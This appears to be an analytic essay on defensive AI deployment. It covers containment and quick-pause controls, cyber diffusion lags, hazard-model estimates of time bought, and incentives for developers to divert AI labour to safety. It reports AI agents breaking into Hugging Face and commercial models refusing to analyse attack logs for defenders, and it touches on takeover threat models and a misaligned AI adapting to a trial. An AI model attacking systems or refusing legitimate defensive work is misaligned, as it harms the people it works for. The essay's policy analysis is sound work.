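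Giving each AI system a narrow task reduces the damage it can do. An AI that repairs a single part of a program doesn't need internet access, passwords or a memory of its earlier jobs. But many serious flaws come from how parts interact, and an AI that sees only one part will miss them. An AI investigator that can't follow an intruder from one computer to the next will see only part of the attack. People also have to divide up the work and combine the results, which takes some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

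Being able to stop the AI quickly provides further protection. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. However, a false alarm could lead staff to switch off an AI defender during a real attack. Half an hour may also be too long if the AI itself is the attacker.

These precautions hinder software repair the least, because developers can divide much of it into small jobs and test each result. They hinder monitoring and verification more, since both need broad access to sensitive records. They hinder strategic advice the most, because an adviser that sees only part of a problem may miss an important consideration, and a weaker model may be unable to tell whether a stronger one's advice is sound. People should make any irreversible decisions, and until there are better reasons to trust these systems,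 governments should mainly ask them for work that officials can check, such as calculations, sources and short-term forecasts.

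## How much time a defensive deployment buys

Checking AI systems closely enough to rely on their patches and alarms slows protective work, so it matters how much time that work gains. The cumulative risk of a catastrophe is the chance that it has happened by a given date. A defensive deployment buys time by delaying the date when this risk reaches a chosen level. If the risk would reach 10% in June 2028 without the deployment and in October 2028 with it, the deployment buys four months.

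Nobody can observe this risk directly. Most of the evidence is about the simpler question of how long attackers have to wait for a capability that defenders already have.

### How far behind attackers are

A developer that withholds a model gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers get a comparable one. Researchers usually estimate its length from the diffusion lag, which is how long open-weight models (those anyone can download) take to match closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between their releases.

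In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag on its index of general capability had averaged four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills. Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June that past trends suggested about eight months, but didn't explain how they got this figure.

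These estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. On 70 short cyber tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where it had to complete many steps in sequence, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. An attacker who wants to automate a whole break-in may therefore have to wait longer for a capable open-weight model than one who wants help with a single step. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence, however, because it has few such networks to test on.

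The lag can also vary between closely related skills. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at writing exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the same model six to seven months behind overall, based on an Epoch AI index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks that mostly test exploit writing.

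The lag also changes over time. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Ee and Kraprayoon's eight months falls in the middle of that range, so it may describe an earlier period. On general capability, Epoch AI had found a lag of only three months in October 2025, so that gap had grown slightly while the cyber gap narrowed. The lag also depends on the model. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found one new open-weight model 93 days behind and another 177.

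All of these figures measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open-weight models have now. Open-weight models may take more or less time to catch up with today's closed models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon they will match the large jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. When GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

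Someone who has the weights also needs hardware that can run the model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on models that companies host on large servers. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a general index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A criminal with only one computer therefore has to wait longer for the same capability, unless they can rent a data centre.

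### What can shorten the wait

Attackers may not wait for an open-weight model. Stealing a model's weights on the day its training ends would reduce the lag to almost nothing. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that a well-funded group could train its own model on a hosted model's answers or buy access through intermediaries.

Several slow routes can add up to a fast one. Suppose attackers would wait six months on average for an open-weight model and twelve months on average for a successful theft. If the two are independent, and each is as likely to happen in one month as in any other, their monthly rates add:

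1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4

The average wait is then four months, even though neither route takes less than six on average.

Spending more to run an older model can also make up for its age. Lyptus Research measured the hacking tasks that AI can do by how long they take human experts. According to The Decoder, this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. But raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could do from 3.1 hours to 10.5. On that trend, the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, as long as the longest lag that AISI measured in 2025. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra spending, a rich attacker could use an old model for attacks that would require a new one on a smaller budget.

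### Who a six-month head start protects

Suppose the lag is six months and defenders start repairs on the first day. A system that they can fix in three months is safe before attackers get the capability. One that needs 18 months stays exposed for 12. The table shows how many months of exposure remain with different head starts:

| Time needed to fix the system | No head start | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
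|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 18 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The disagreement between four and eight months matters most for systems that take about that long to repair. It makes no difference to the systems that are quickest to repair, and the slowest stay exposed for most of a year or longer under every estimate.

The repair time has to include every stage up to installation on users' machines, so it is longer than most figures for patching. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that applying a patch after its release can take from a few days to several months.

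In reality, neither side's timing is this predictable. Commey treats both times as random and works out the chance that a defender has protection running before an attacker gets a substitute. If the developer never releases the model, the chance is:

attacker's average wait / (attacker's average wait + defender's average deployment time)

If the lag averages six months, a defender who needs three months on average has a 6 / (6 + 3) ≈ 67% chance of being ready in time, and one who needs 18 months on average has a 25% chance. The fixed dates in the table therefore overstate the fast defender's chance of being ready and understate the slow one's.

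Commey also gives a case in which attackers need three months on average, defenders need two years, and the developer holds the model back for one year. The defenders then succeed only 11% of the time. Holding the model back forever wouldn't raise this above 3/27, or about 11%. Helping defenders deploy faster would raise it much more.

Restricting a model can put defenders further behind if attackers have other ways to get one and defenders don't. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. Commey reports that they first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Nobody has published how long the refusals delayed them.

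However, exposure doesn't always lead to harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says of AI progress in general that new capabilities may arrive faster than people can respond, but existing restrictions may already cover the new danger. Converting months of exposure into time bought therefore also requires knowing how dangerous each month is.

### A simple hazard model

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of the real risk.

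Suppose the hazard rate starts at h per month and doubles every D months as AI improves. After t months, it is h × 2^(t/D). Adding up the hazard from the start until month T gives:

total hazard = (h × D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

ln 2 is about 0.69. The chance of a catastrophe by month T is 1 − e^(−total hazard), so the risk reaches 10% when the total hazard is about 0.105.

Now suppose a defence removes a fraction r of the hazard in every month. The total then grows more slowly, and reaches the same level at a later month, T′:

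(1 − r) × (2^(T′/D) − 1) = 2^(T/D) − 1

If T is several times as long as D, the powers of two are much larger than 1, and leaving out both 1s changes the answer very little:

2^(T′/D) ≈ 2^(T/D) / (1 − r)

Taking logarithms to base 2 and multiplying by D gives the time bought:

T′ − T ≈ D × log2(1 / (1 − r))

If the hazard doubles every D months, it takes D months to return to its earlier level after being halved. With a doubling time of four months, halving the hazard gains about four months, and removing 90% of it gains about 13.

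The approximation works well for a hazard that starts at 1% a year and doubles every four months, with a risk limit of 10%:

| Share of the hazard removed | Risk reaches 10% after | Time bought | Time bought, by the short formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 months | – | – |
| 50% | 21.9 months | 3.9 months | 4.0 months |
| 75% | 25.9 months | 7.8 months | 8.0 months |
| 90% | 31.1 months | 13.1 months | 13.3 months |
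| 99% | 44.4 months | 26.3 months | 26.6 months |

A defence has to remove nearly all of the hazard to buy much time, because each halving of the remaining hazard buys only four months. Increasing the reduction from 90% to 99% buys as much time as the first 90% did, even though it removes only a tenth as much hazard.

The table also assumes that the defence works from the first day. If it halves the hazard only from month 12, it buys about 2.9 months. If it takes 16 months to deploy, it buys 1.5 months.

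### Why a slowdown makes defence worth more

If the hazard instead stays constant at 1% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 10% after about ten and a half years. Halving the hazard doubles that to about 21 years, so the same defence buys more than a decade rather than four months.

Protective work may therefore gain much more time when governments also slow AI down. In the example, the hazard has reached 8% a year by month 12. If governments stopped AI development then and the hazard stayed at that level, a further 10% risk would build up over about 16 months. A defence that halved the hazard would extend this to about 32 months. The defence would buy about 16 months during the halt, compared with four during a race.

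A real halt wouldn't keep the hazard perfectly constant, because people would keep finding new uses for existing models. But the comparison supports Cotra's view that a pause and protective work complement each other. It also means MIRI's researchers have more reason to want good defences than their doubts about AI labour might suggest.

### What could make the estimates wrong

The hazard is unknown, but its starting level has little effect on how much time halving it buys. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the risk would reach 10% after 31 months instead of 18, but halving the hazard would still buy four months. With a starting hazard of 10% a year, it would buy three. The time bought depends much more on how fast the hazard grows. If a hazard starting at 1% a year doubled every 12 months instead of every four, halving it would buy about 11 months.

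An AI that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, so the growth of AI capability may not show how much time a defensive deployment buys. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's calculation that the length of task AI can do doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The hazard, however, might hardly change for a year and then jump when a model learns the last step of an attack or when a capable model becomes cheap to use. AISI estimates that a full attempt on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model doesn't get as far.

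The share of the hazard that a defence removes is just as uncertain. Anthropic can count the flaws its models find, but fixing half the known flaws may remove far less than half the hazard, as in the earlier calculation with 100 flaws.

Defences also tend to cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Suppose half of the hazard comes from cyberattacks and half from engineered viruses. Removing 90% of the cyber hazard removes only 45% of the total, which buys about 3.4 months instead of 13. Even perfect cyber defence would buy only four months, because the hazard from viruses would keep growing.

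otto.barten and Martin apply this reasoning to an AI takeover. Several imperfect defences can together be strong if an attacker has to get past all of them. But if victory in a single area, such as control of one weapon of mass destruction, is enough for a takeover, the attacker can choose the weakest area and ignore the rest.

This is one reason the time gained from different measures doesn't add up. In the example with two equal threats, removing 90% of the hazard from viruses would also buy 3.4 months by itself. Doing both buys 13 months, almost twice the sum of the separate gains. The second measure adds so much because it reduces the threat that made up most of the remaining hazard.

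Measures that stop the same attacks have the opposite problem. If a patch and a monitor would each stop the same half of all attacks, using both buys no more time than using one. Estimating the effect of each measure separately and adding up the months could therefore give a total that is too high or too low.

Attackers also respond to defences. Suppose a defence removes 90% of the hazard for a year before attackers find a way around it. It delays the date at which the risk reaches 10% by about six weeks, rather than 13 months. It delays the date at which the risk reaches 3% by three and a half months, because the risk would otherwise have reached 3% while the defence was still working.

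Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its repair and exploit it before users install the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. A repair therefore buys more time when users get the update sooner.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how attackers and defenders adapt to each other. In its equations, prevention slows the growth of attackers' capability, because people invest less in attacking when there are fewer easy targets. But more capable attackers also find new targets, so a fixed amount of prevention can't neutralise every future attack. Prevention works however capable attackers become only if it makes a dangerous action truly impossible,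 for instance by giving an AI agent no means of taking it.

A defence that slows the growth of the hazard can buy more time than one that reduces the hazard once. If the doubling time in the example rose from four months to six, the risk would reach 10% nearly six months later, compared with four months later if the hazard were halved.

A defence may fail to buy any time if developers respond to it by moving faster, even if each release is safer than it would have been. For example, a company might decide that it can safely release a model sooner because hospitals and power grids are now harder to attack. Suppose a defence halves the hazard, but AI progress then speeds up so that the hazard doubles every three months instead of every four. The risk reaches 10% after 17.7 months, slightly sooner than with no defence.

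### Calendar months and months of research

Extra time helps mainly because people can use it to make AI safe, so the amount of alignment research they do matters more than the number of months. Protective work uses some of the same people and chips as that research. In the example, halving the hazard extends the time available from 18 months to 22. If alignment research loses 10% of its resources throughout, it gets the equivalent of 0.9 × 22 ≈ 20 months of full effort, a gain of two months instead of four. If it loses a quarter, it gets only 16.5 months, less than the original 18.

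A stronger defence can justify diverting a much larger share of resources from alignment research. A defence that removes 90% of the hazard extends 18 months to 31, so alignment research still gains overall if it loses less than about 42% of its resources. This assumes that the resources are interchangeable. Many are not, so defence may take less from alignment research than this calculation assumes.

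The extra months also come at the end, when AI systems can do the most work. If AI has tripled the speed of safety research by then, researchers can do as much in four extra months as they did in a year at the old pace. Four months would be a substantial addition to the 12 months that Cotra expects the transition to take by default. But if human understanding limits the research, as Greenblatt and Larsen expect, the extra time adds only four months of reading and checking.

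Withholding a model can gain time but delay some safety research. AISI points out that some safety research needs direct access to a model's weights, so researchers outside the company can't begin that work until the weights are available. A developer could reduce this delay by giving selected researchers early access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for cyber defenders.

### Published figures for particular measures

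Some delays in releasing model weights are easy to look up. Commey notes that OpenAI published the largest version of its 2019 language model GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model. Axios reports that Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

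These are the longest delays the measures could have caused, and they apply only to people who had no other way to get a similar model. A two-week delay would be long enough for a company that can repair and update its systems in ten days. For a system that takes 18 months to fix, the same delay would remove less than 3% of the exposure.

Estimates for political measures are much larger. Scher and colleagues expect about six months from an American pause, and Lifland's figures imply roughly five years from a verified slowdown. Both estimates measure only the delay until somebody builds a dangerous system, so they leave out any risk that grows in the meantime. By the definition used here, the slowdown would buy less than five years if misuse of existing models became common while it lasted, and more if governments used the time to build good defences.

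Researchers have also built models of when to release AI, but they had to set many of the numbers by judgement. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats release as a game between an attacker and a defender, who is protected by having the more capable model. It uses estimates of the two sides' capabilities elicited with language models instead of direct measurements. It also assumes the defender can see everything the attacker does, which makes the defender stronger than a real one would be.

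Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Giving defenders the model first and releasing it later was the best policy in 31% of the combinations. Releasing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 44%, and keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18%. When Commey allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, the share for developer control rose to 32%. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to test, so they don't measure how likely each policy is to be best in reality.

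### Data that would help

Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured. The most important for estimating a head start are how long capable attackers take to get a substitute by any route, how long different kinds of defender take to do the same, and how long defenders then need to turn a model into working protection. The other three are how many attackers would be enabled only by a public release, how much wider participation adds to defence, and how often safeguards block honest defenders.

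Developers and governments could collect some of this now. For each important model, they could record when the developer announced it, when customers could first use it, when its weights became available, and when particular hospitals or utilities had protection running. In July 2026, the White House set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to pass AI-discovered software flaws to the people who can fix them. According to Commey, its announcement included no figures for how quickly people fixed the flaws. Publishing those times, along with the flaws still unfixed, would show whether the head start was long enough.

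Measuring how much of the hazard a defence removes requires a comparison group. A government that can't equip every hospital at once could choose at random which ones get AI tools first, then compare break-ins between the two groups. Suppose 10 of 200 hospitals with the tools suffer a serious break-in within a year, and 20 of 200 without them do. The best estimate is that the tools remove half of the hazard, which would buy four months if the hazard doubles every four months. But with so few break-ins, the 95% confidence interval runs from no benefit to a reduction of about three quarters, which corresponds to buying between zero and roughly eight months.

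With 2,000 hospitals in each group and the same rates, the range would narrow to between 2.7 and 5.3 months. The estimate would still apply only to ordinary break-ins at hospitals. The same tools might do far less against a misaligned AI that had read about the trial.

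## Whether developers will divert the labour

Protective work buys time only if somebody puts enough AI labour into it, and AI companies will control most of that labour. They say they will use AI heavily for safety. Cotra thinks that if this plan fails, the most likely reason will be that the companies didn't carry it out on a large enough scale.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagined a company whose AI systems could do the work of 100,000 very smart people, with perhaps only 100 of those, or 0.1%, working on safety. That might still be more labour than the company's human safety staff had ever supplied, but it would be small compared with how fast everything else was moving. As of October 2025, when she spoke, no company had said what fraction of its AI labour, or even its human labour, it would give to safety once AI began to automate AI research. She thought companies were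 more likely to assign too little AI labour to safety than misaligned systems were to deliberately withhold their help.

A company could also intend to divert the labour but fail to do it in time. Large corporations find sudden changes hard, and Wiblin pointed out that leaders who hadn't planned ahead might spend what little time they had debating what to do.

### Why holding out pays

Suppose two equally capable developers compete for a market worth 100. Each can divert half of its AI labour to safety. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the market is 30% if neither does so, 20% if one does and 10% if both do. Developers that make the same choice share the market equally. If only one diverts labour, it falls behind and gets 20, while its rival gets 80. Multiplying a developer's share by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gives what it can expect to earn:

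| | Rival diverts labour | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer diverts labour | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |
| Developer doesn't | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 0.7 × 50 = 35 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more if both divert labour (45) than if neither does (35), but each gains 19 by not diverting labour, whatever its rival does. So neither diverts labour, and each ends up with 35.

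The dilemma disappears if a developer loses little by diverting labour alone. With these numbers, a developer that could keep 44 of the market instead of 20 would gain by diverting labour even if its rival didn't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason to think the loss may be smaller than it looks. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". But recruits and customers can't currently see how a company uses its AI labour, so they can't reward it for diverting some. Amodei also admits that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by being ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to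 race to superintelligence.

The table also assumes that a developer cares about a catastrophe only because it would lose its business. If its leaders counted a catastrophe as a further loss of more than 190, nearly twice the value of the whole market, they would divert labour whatever their rival did. Leaders who thought all three risks were a tenth as large would have to count it as a loss of about 2,900 to do the same. The developer least worried about the risks therefore has the most reason to keep racing, and the faster it goes, the more other developers lose by being cautious.

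### What the companies did in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a way for developers and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to Quartz. A staff letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. Two months later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

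He proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This is some evidence for the race to the top, although giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up half of a company's research labour.

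OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it also shifted resources towards safety. On 25 September it suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It later said it did this to carry out safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", in the words of The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. At the end of November it was unclear whether the pause was over, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

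Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It now has public shareholders, who may be less patient with such delays.

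These are real sacrifices, and few people would have predicted them a year earlier. But although Anthropic has given headcounts, neither company appears to have said what share of its computing power or AI labour now goes to safety, so Cotra's complaint still stands on that point.

### Stopping is not redirecting

A company that stops a training run frees chips and staff, which it can use for safety work, serving customers or other research on making AI more capable. Suppose the run was using 40% of the company's chips. If the share used for safety rises from 5% to 8% and the other 37 points go to serving customers, the company has slowed its AI development but redirected very few of the freed chips to safety.

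OpenAI's September pause is hard to judge because the company hasn't said where the freed computing power went. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) also points out that the company released a new model four days after the pause began.

Holding back a release redirects even less labour. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. This delays the spread of a capability, but Anthropic can keep using the model, and may have more chips for research because customers aren't using them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, seemed to have this kind of restraint in mind when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (*Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step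 Plan*, Outlook India). *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei's own list of costly safety decisions, which includes holding Mythos back for four months and turning away firms under Chinese state control. Both decisions show that Anthropic will give up revenue, but they aren't evidence that it will divert labour from research.

The staff transfers are better evidence that developers are redirecting labour, because many of these people came from the teams that train and run new models. Some AI labour has moved too. Claude is helping to write replacements for software that Anthropic used to get from outside suppliers, and the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. However, the number of fixes doesn't show how much labour they took, or how much went into making the next model more capable. AI systems could also take over the research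 that the transferred engineers left, and capabilities might then advance almost as fast as before.

After Anthropic trains a more capable model, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that security and alignment teams can use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Safety work therefore gets the new model's labour before capabilities research does.

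Two weeks is short, though. If a company trained such a model every four months, its capability researchers would be without the newest model about 12% of the time, and they could keep using the previous one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would be 50 to 75% of the time. The two-developer example would predict this gap between what he recommends for everyone and what Anthropic does alone. He says the company may lengthen its two-week wait.

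### Raising the share on a schedule

Cotra would like companies to steadily raise the share of their internal AI use that goes to safety as the systems improve, so that they don't need a huge jump at the end. With a schedule for these increases, outsiders could also see a company break its promise on a small step, long before the most important one.

The schedule has to start soon enough. A company that began at 5% and added five points every three months would need more than two years to reach 50%. If it waited until AI was automating AI research, and the transition then took the 12 months that Cotra expects, it would reach only 25%. The company could instead tie the increases to measured progress, for example by adding ten points each time AI research speeds up by another 50%.

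A company can also abandon a public promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year.

### Contracts between rivals

A binding contract would solve the problem in the two-developer example if the penalty for breaking it were greater than the 19 that a developer gains by holding out. Wiblin suggested a contract in which companies each agree to devote 50% of their computing power to safety, so that none loses its relative position. Cotra replied that this would probably raise big antitrust problems. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a promise to put less effort into better products looks a lot like such an agreement, even when the motive is safety.

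Governments could make an exception for agreements on safety labour while forbidding companies to discuss prices or customers. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants companies to start setting voluntary standards together now, because laws take time.

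OpenAI's proposal of 30 November shows how far the companies are from a contract. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and it wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base these thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and Webtekno notes that OpenAI proposed no way to enforce the limits. Even if the arrangement worked, it would govern when a company may pass each threshold, but not how much labour the company puts into safety.

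### Defining safety work in law

A law requiring every developer to spend half of its computing power on safety would be hard to enforce, Cotra argues, because somebody would have to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Securing a model's weights keeps them from attackers and also protects trade secrets. If 10% of a company's work were clearly for safety, 60% clearly for capabilities and 30% arguably for both, the company could report a safety share anywhere from 10% to 40% without obviously lying. Auditors would have to question team leaders about the purpose of each project, and Cotra says this would require regulators with much deeper technical knowledge than governments now have.

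Restricting particular uses of AI may be easier than requiring developers to devote a minimum share of labour to safety. Under Amodei's waiting period, a regulator would only have to decide whether a company used a new model to improve AI during a fixed number of days. Companies and regulators would still have disputes, since better testing tools can help capability researchers too, but the regulator would have less to classify. The waiting period is part of his outline for legislation, which also covers risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. None of these measures appears to set a minimum share of labour for safety.

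Making developers legally liable for the harm they cause would also change their incentives. Amodei and thezvi both want to keep this liability, and both think it isn't enough. One reason may be that the damages needed to change a developer's decision are more than a court could collect. In the two-developer example, a developer would divert labour by itself only if it expected to lose a further 190, but even the winner's business is worth only 80. A catastrophe might also leave nobody to sue.

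Governments can avoid much of the definition problem by paying for protective work themselves. Anthropic's June legislative framework combined duties for the largest developers with public investment in resilience to biological and cyber attacks, according to The Decoder.

### Buying the labour from outside

Philanthropic funders could also buy AI labour and choose the work themselves, but the developers might not sell it. A company with a large lead might keep its best systems secret and use them to extend that lead. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when AI starts to automate AI research, and thinks competition would then force them to sell access. She is much less sure about what happens later, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI is improving itself.

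Safety measures can block outside buyers as well. While Anthropic withholds its newest models from general release, a charity that wants to use them for biological defence must get special permission or use older ones. Developers could avoid this by including funders and the groups they support in managed access.

Price is the other obstacle, since using its chips for research may be worth more to a developer than anything a charity could pay. Cotra suggests that funders hold investments that rise in value with the price of computing power, such as shares in the chip maker Nvidia. If that price tripled, a funder with $1 billion in cash could buy only a third as much computing power as before. If half of the money were in shares that also tripled, the funder would have $2 billion and could buy two thirds as much. Funders could also own chips, rent them out in normal times and take them back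 when needed, though they would still need a developer's permission to run its best models on them.

Funders may also hesitate. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee typically proposed a grant and had to convince two to four layers of managers, a process poorly suited to deciding on a billion-dollar purchase in a few weeks. Wiblin imagined donors delaying because they feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra proposes that funders keep testing which grantees' work AI can do, and track spending on AI labour separately so that this spending can grow before the emergency.

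### What disclosure would show a diversion

Cotra wants companies to report how they divide their staff, the AI systems they run internally and their fine-tuning effort (further training for particular tasks) between safety and capabilities. They would need to report totals as well as shares. Suppose a company's AI labour grows from the equivalent of 100,000 people in January, with 1,000 on safety, to 200,000 in July, with 4,000 on safety. It could truthfully say it had quadrupled its safety effort, but safety's share would have risen only from 1% to 2%, and labour on capabilities would have nearly doubled, from 99,000 to 196,000.

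The reports should also use the same categories every time, or a company could raise its reported safety share by relabelling projects. They should list which models the safety teams used, because a thousand copies of an old model may be much less useful than the same number of copies of the newest. After a pause, they should show how the company used the freed chips.

Companies can't be the only judges of these figures. Amodei has conceded that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Thezvi thinks a determined company could probably game any rules written for such reports.

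Embedded evaluators could check a sample instead. Suppose a company claims that 20% of its computing power goes to safety. Evaluators pick 400 chip-hours at random from its records, find out what each was used for, and count 40 as safety work. Their estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of about three points, so the claim is almost certainly wrong by their definition of safety work. They could publish that result without revealing any of the company's experiments.

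Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Thezvi says that they and their counterparts at OpenAI haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. To check whether a company had diverted AI labour, the evaluators would need only the records of what its chips were doing and permission to ask its teams about a random sample of jobs.
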